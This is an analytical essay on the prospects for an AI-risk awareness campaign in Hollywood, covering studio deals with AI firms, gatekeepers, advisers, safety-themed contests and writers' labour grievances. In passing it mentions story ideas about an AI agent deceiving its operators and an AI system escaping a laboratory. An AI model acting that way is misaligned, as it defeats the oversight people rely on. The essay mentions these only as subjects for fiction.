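The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but it agrees with Diamandis about the films. Its *Worldbuilding competition* calls media depictions of the future "overwhelmingly dystopian", and the institute offered up to $100,000 for plausible, hopeful worlds with powerful AI in them. The complaint probably has some merit, since the two come from opposing sides.

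The complaint that all films about AI are dark is overstated, since *WALL-E* and *Big Hero 6* both have lovable robots. A large number of dark films also doesn't show that audiences are too frightened. Nearly all films about nuclear war are dark, and few people would ask for more cheerful ones. The complaint is stronger about the stock character of a robot that hates its makers. A more accurate film would remedy that, but it might be just as frightening, and a prize for optimism is unlikely to produce it.

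### AI money in the studios

Google also owns part of A24, the independent studio behind *Backrooms*. *Google invests $75 million in A24* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this was Google's first stake in a film company. A24's filmmakers got access to research at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in return for their feedback. The deal barred Google from using A24's film library. It was still unpopular, according to *Google and A24's AI Partnership Announcement Is Not Going Down Well* (Howard, 2026), and A24 had to explain that the work would not resemble the AI video generators people dislike.

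In a larger deal that soon collapsed, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI also said that Disney would become a major customer. In March 2026 OpenAI decided to drop Sora, and the two companies began winding down the partnership, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported. Google has approached the big studios about licensing characters and storylines to train its models, and MediaPost suggests that the fees could run to billions of dollars.

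Other AI developers don't need to buy into a studio because they already own video platforms. Amazon and Apple run streaming services, and Google owns YouTube. In 1988 the brewers were important advertisers on the networks but didn't run them.

Nobody has shown that any of these ties changed a script, but an executive hoping to sign a licence with Google could see, without being told, that a series about a reckless AI company might be awkward. Climate outreach met this sort of unspoken resistance from the networks. But studios also have disputes with AI companies. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney in 2025 for copying their characters.

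AI companies, some of whose leaders have called for a slowdown, may not oppose every message. They would have little reason to fight a line in which a nurse insists on reading an AI agent's orders. They might even support it, as brewers supported the designated driver, because it lets customers keep using the product. They would have more reason to resist a drama that favoured strict legal liability or a ban on the largest models. Such measures might do the most to reduce the danger, but the companies also have the most to lose from them. AI risk therefore meets the condition of having no organised opponent only when the requested change is small.

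### Seven companies instead of three networks

Jay Winsten of Harvard could reach three-quarters of the American public through a friend at each of three networks. That audience has since scattered. According to the ratings company Nielsen, streaming accounted for 44.8 per cent of American television viewing in May 2025, slightly more than broadcast and cable combined, and YouTube alone accounted for 12.5 per cent.

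The number of programmes has grown much more than the number of companies that control them. The Writers Guild of America's summary of its 2026 contract sets out payments from eight large streaming services, which belong to seven companies. Three of those companies also own ABC, CBS and NBC. A merger between two of the seven may soon reduce the number to six. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Backs WGA, State AG Opposition to Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery Merger*, reports that in July 2026 the actors' union joined writers and state attorneys general in opposing it. The merger would leave a campaigner with fewer executives to persuade, but a single refusal would rule out more shows.

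An agreement from any one of these executives helps a campaign less than it did in 1988. Under the actors' new contract, a streaming service owes extra money when a fifth of its subscribers watch a title within 90 days, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. A show can therefore count as a hit even if four in five of the service's subscribers haven't seen it. People also watch at different times, so a campaign can't surround an episode with announcements as the networks did over the 1988 holidays.

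People who make online videos don't need a showrunner or network executive to approve their message. The Frame Fellowship, which trains and funds people who make online videos and other material about AI safety, produced more than 260 pieces in eight weeks. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* puts their total at over 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views per piece, and a view can last a few seconds. By comparison, the nuclear episode of *Madam Secretary* had 8.73 million viewers in one evening. But online creators can respond to a bill or a public consultation within days, which a television drama can't.

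### Who could vouch for a campaign

Harvard also had Grant Tinker, whom writers and executives already respected, to make its introductions. The most obvious candidate to do this for AI risk is the producer Kathleen Kennedy. Since November 2023, she and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, have brought together filmmakers, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley for private talks about AI. By August 2026 the meetings had grown to 120 people. Rushfield (2026), who attended many of them, writes in *First Look* that Mira Lane, a Google vice-president, is involved. Lane likes the institute as a neutral meeting place because the heads of the big studios and all the guilds sit on its board.

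Kennedy's meetings are about using AI to make films, and nothing suggests that she wants to lobby writers about catastrophe. Tinker had no second purpose of this kind. If Kennedy took up AI risk, the technology companies in her meetings might feel that she had turned against them. Still, the group's first public statement favours filmmaking tools that stay under detailed human control, so its members might accept a line of dialogue asking for the same control over AI in a hospital.

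Christopher Nolan is another possibility. He made *Oppenheimer*, about the scientist who led the work on the first atomic bomb, and he heads the Directors Guild of America. In November 2026 he praised the "excellent language and guardrails" on AI that the guild had negotiated with the studios, according to *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026). Executives would take his call, but so far he is speaking for directors as workers, and a campaign on AI risk would need months of his time for a different purpose.

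AI risk partly meets the gatekeeper condition. A few people can still grant most of the access to Hollywood, and at least two others have the standing to ask them for it. But each point of access now reaches a smaller audience, and neither of the two who could ask has volunteered.

### Whom writers would believe

The CDC was a useful source for screenwriters because it had no product to sell and could usually give one answer. AI has no equivalent source, because its leading experts often work for the companies that build it and disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it.

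A university could host the advice, as the University of Southern California does for health. Stanford has tried something similar on a small scale. In *Stories for the Future 2024*, Levent (2025) describes a day and a half in which 11 science fiction filmmakers and AI researchers met, then worked in pairs to turn research papers into scenes. The organisers ruled out scenes about AI as a person or as a threat. This was a sensible way to steer writers away from familiar stories, but it also excluded the subject that AI risk campaigners care about. Universities are not necessarily independent either, since many AI researchers take grants from technology companies or later work for them.

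The Science and Entertainment Exchange already has the access to Hollywood that a new service would lack. The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the American government, launched it in 2008 with help from the director Jerry Zucker and the producer Janet Zucker. It introduces writers and filmmakers to scientists who answer their questions, much as Hollywood, Health & Society does for medicine. It could find a writer someone who understands how AI agents fail, and it does not campaign on AI. But, as with nuclear policy, the choice of expert would affect what the writer heard.

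Government institutes that test AI models know a good deal about what can go wrong, but they answer to politicians. In 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department, under an administration that has resisted slowing AI down. Writers suspected Harvard of slipping propaganda into their scripts, so they would probably not welcome storylines from a government department. The CDC avoided this problem by paying a university to do its outreach.

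AI safety organisations are knowledgeable and highly motivated, but many also want particular laws. In 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute publicly called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Its staff could give a writer accurate facts and still seem like the advocacy groups that drove writers to call the CDC. A service that had several funders and introduced writers to experts who disagreed would be easier to trust, but harder to use, because writers on a deadline want a single answer. AI risk doesn't yet meet this condition, although there are people who could meet it.

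### What AI safety groups offer writers

The Future of Life Institute has come closest to paying for regular consultation. It gave Hollywood, Health & Society $170,000, according to its *University of Southern California* (2023). The money was for work on nuclear weapons and irresponsible uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and for encouraging positive visions of a future with AI. Split across three subjects, the grant would not have paid for much work on each.

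Hollywood, Health & Society had already held events for writers on AI. One panel, listed among the Norman Lear Center's news, covered AI-driven weapons, including the small killer drones that campaigners call "slaughterbots". A later webcast covered how AI might improve old age. Neither appears to have led to a storyline.

The rest of the outreach consists mainly of contests, and the hopeful ones did not all come from the companies.

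| Contest | Backers | Prizes | What entrants had to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding competition | Future of Life Institute | Up to $100,000 | A plausible, hopeful world with powerful AI |
| Blue Sky, awarded 2023 | Hollywood, Health & Society, Future of Life Institute and others | $20,000, plus $7,500 for each of five finalists | A television pilot that included a beneficial use of AI |
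| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $20,000, plus five prizes of $10,000 | Educational material on the risks of superintelligence |
| Keep The Future Human, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Over $100,000 | Digital media about an essay on AI's future |
| Future Vision XPRIZE, 2026 | XPRIZE, Google and others | $3.5 million | A short film or trailer about an optimistic future |

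Only Blue Sky asked for television scripts. Script Magazine's *Hollywood, Health & Society Announces Contest Call for Script Entries* gives the rules, which also required themes of racial equity, climate and peace. Nearly 100 writers entered, and Hollywood, Health & Society (2023) gave the main prize to Oriana Schwindt for *Merryville*, a murder mystery in a small utopian town in Pennsylvania. The contest found a new writer with an original idea, but it offered no help to writers on established dramas who wanted to know how an AI agent might deceive its operators.

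The later contests dealt more directly with AI risk but had less to do with television. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* drew more than 180 submissions of educational material. The institute's *Keep The Future Human Creative Contest* accepted infographics and interactive demonstrations as well as videos and stories. Such work can inform people who look for it, but it has no built-in audience.

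No AI safety organisation appears to run a lasting consulting service for screenwriters. That includes the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit whose co-founder Tristan Harris was a central figure in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary about social media. Plausible Studios, a collective of writers with experience in AI research, forecasting and journalism, does offer to advise on stories about AI futures. It doesn't name its staff, clients or funders, so it is hard to tell how much advising it has done.

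There has been just as little evaluation. The Norman Lear Center's *Publications* lists dozens of studies of film and television, but none with a title about AI risk. The nearest is a survey of nearly 4,000 people about *The Social Dilemma*, in which viewers knew more than non-viewers about the persuasive tricks of social media and were more supportive of government regulation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants entertainment to build support for technology laws, although the film is a documentary, and people who already distrusted Facebook had more reason to watch it.

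### Writers and actors with a grievance

Almost all screenwriters have a personal reason to care about AI, as many did about drunk driving, so an adviser who calls a writers' room won't have to explain why the subject matters. Ng found people in the industry angry that companies had trained models on their work without consent or payment, worried about their jobs, and tired of hearing that the technology was unstoppable.

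Writers and actors are also organised. In December 2025 the director Daniel Kwan, the producer Jonathan Wang, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and others launched the Creators Coalition on AI to set terms for how AI is used. Kwan and Wang sat on Ng's panel. A campaigner looking for sympathetic people in Hollywood could start with the coalition's supporters.

But their complaints are mostly about work. The coalition's main concerns are consent and payment, jobs, deepfakes and the place of people in creative work. The new guild contracts have a similar focus. Companies must tell the writers' guild if they license its members' scripts to train a commercial AI system, and the guild can ask to discuss payment. The contract doesn't guarantee payment, so writers will probably still have this complaint when it expires. Actors won limits on "synthetic performers", AI-generated actors who don't copy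 a real person. A producer who wants to use one must show that it adds "significant additional value", and the union can take disputes to arbitration.

When warnings of human extinction filled the news in September 2026, the technology news site The Verge asked Disney, Netflix, Amazon and others for their reactions. None replied, according to an excerpt in Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026). The unions did reply, and urged the public to stay focused on what AI was already doing. They have good reason to, since unions exist to protect their members' livelihoods and actors face a more immediate danger from losing work to AI than from humans losing control of it.

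A writers' room left to itself might therefore produce a story about a voice actor whose studio copies her voice. The story could be accurate and moving but still leave viewers thinking that a fair contract would solve the problem. Network executives would probably prefer that story too. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public put existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Viewers could also dismiss a series about dangerous AI as self-serving because its writers had been fighting AI companies over money.

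The writers' grievance seems more likely to help than to hurt, provided advisers work with it. In a hospital drama, the nurse who insists on reading the AI agent's orders could be the person whose job the hospital plans to cut. After she leaves, her colleagues overlook an error with a blood thinner. This plot is about work, but it also shows how human control fails when nobody has the time or authority to exercise it. A plot about an AI system escaping from a laboratory would be much harder to tie to the grievance, because an adviser would have to interest writers in something beyond their own dispute.

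### Enough money, but no settled message

AI safety has enough money for a long campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade persuading elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Harvard's campaign needed only $1 million in grants, plus the donated airtime. The NRDC's climate fellowship costs even less, with $360,000 in grants to writers over six rounds. Cleveland Film lists NBCUniversal and the talent agency CAA among the fellowship's partners. AI safety donors could pay for a similar fellowship and a small consulting staff for decades.

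AI risk advocates would need patience. The Norman Lear Center and the climate consultancy Good Energy found that only 2.8 per cent of 37,453 film and television scripts contained any climate-related words. In a later study of 35,120 scripts, mentions of "climate change" had risen by 33 per cent. This was progress from a low base, but it came more than thirty years after the Environmental Media Association first met. It is also unclear how much of the increase was due to outreach, because writers had lived through the same heat waves and wildfires as everyone else.

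News coverage could support an AI campaign for some time. Cheng (2026), in *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, describes how a former Anthropic employee's warning set off another public debate as calls for oversight grew. Laws are also under discussion. But such heavy coverage makes AI harder to write about for television than drunk driving, which stayed much the same problem from one season to the next, because writers can't know what people will be arguing about when an episode airs.

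Harvard also repeated one phrase for four seasons. In about four years, the Future of Life Institute has backed hopeful imagined worlds, then warnings about superintelligence, then an essay about keeping the future human. Each may have been worth doing, but someone who saw all three would not have heard the same request twice. AI risk partly meets this condition, because campaigners have the money and news coverage to repeat a message, but they lack one they expect to still want on television in 2030. "Nobody's read it" might last that long if hospitals still employ people to read the orders.
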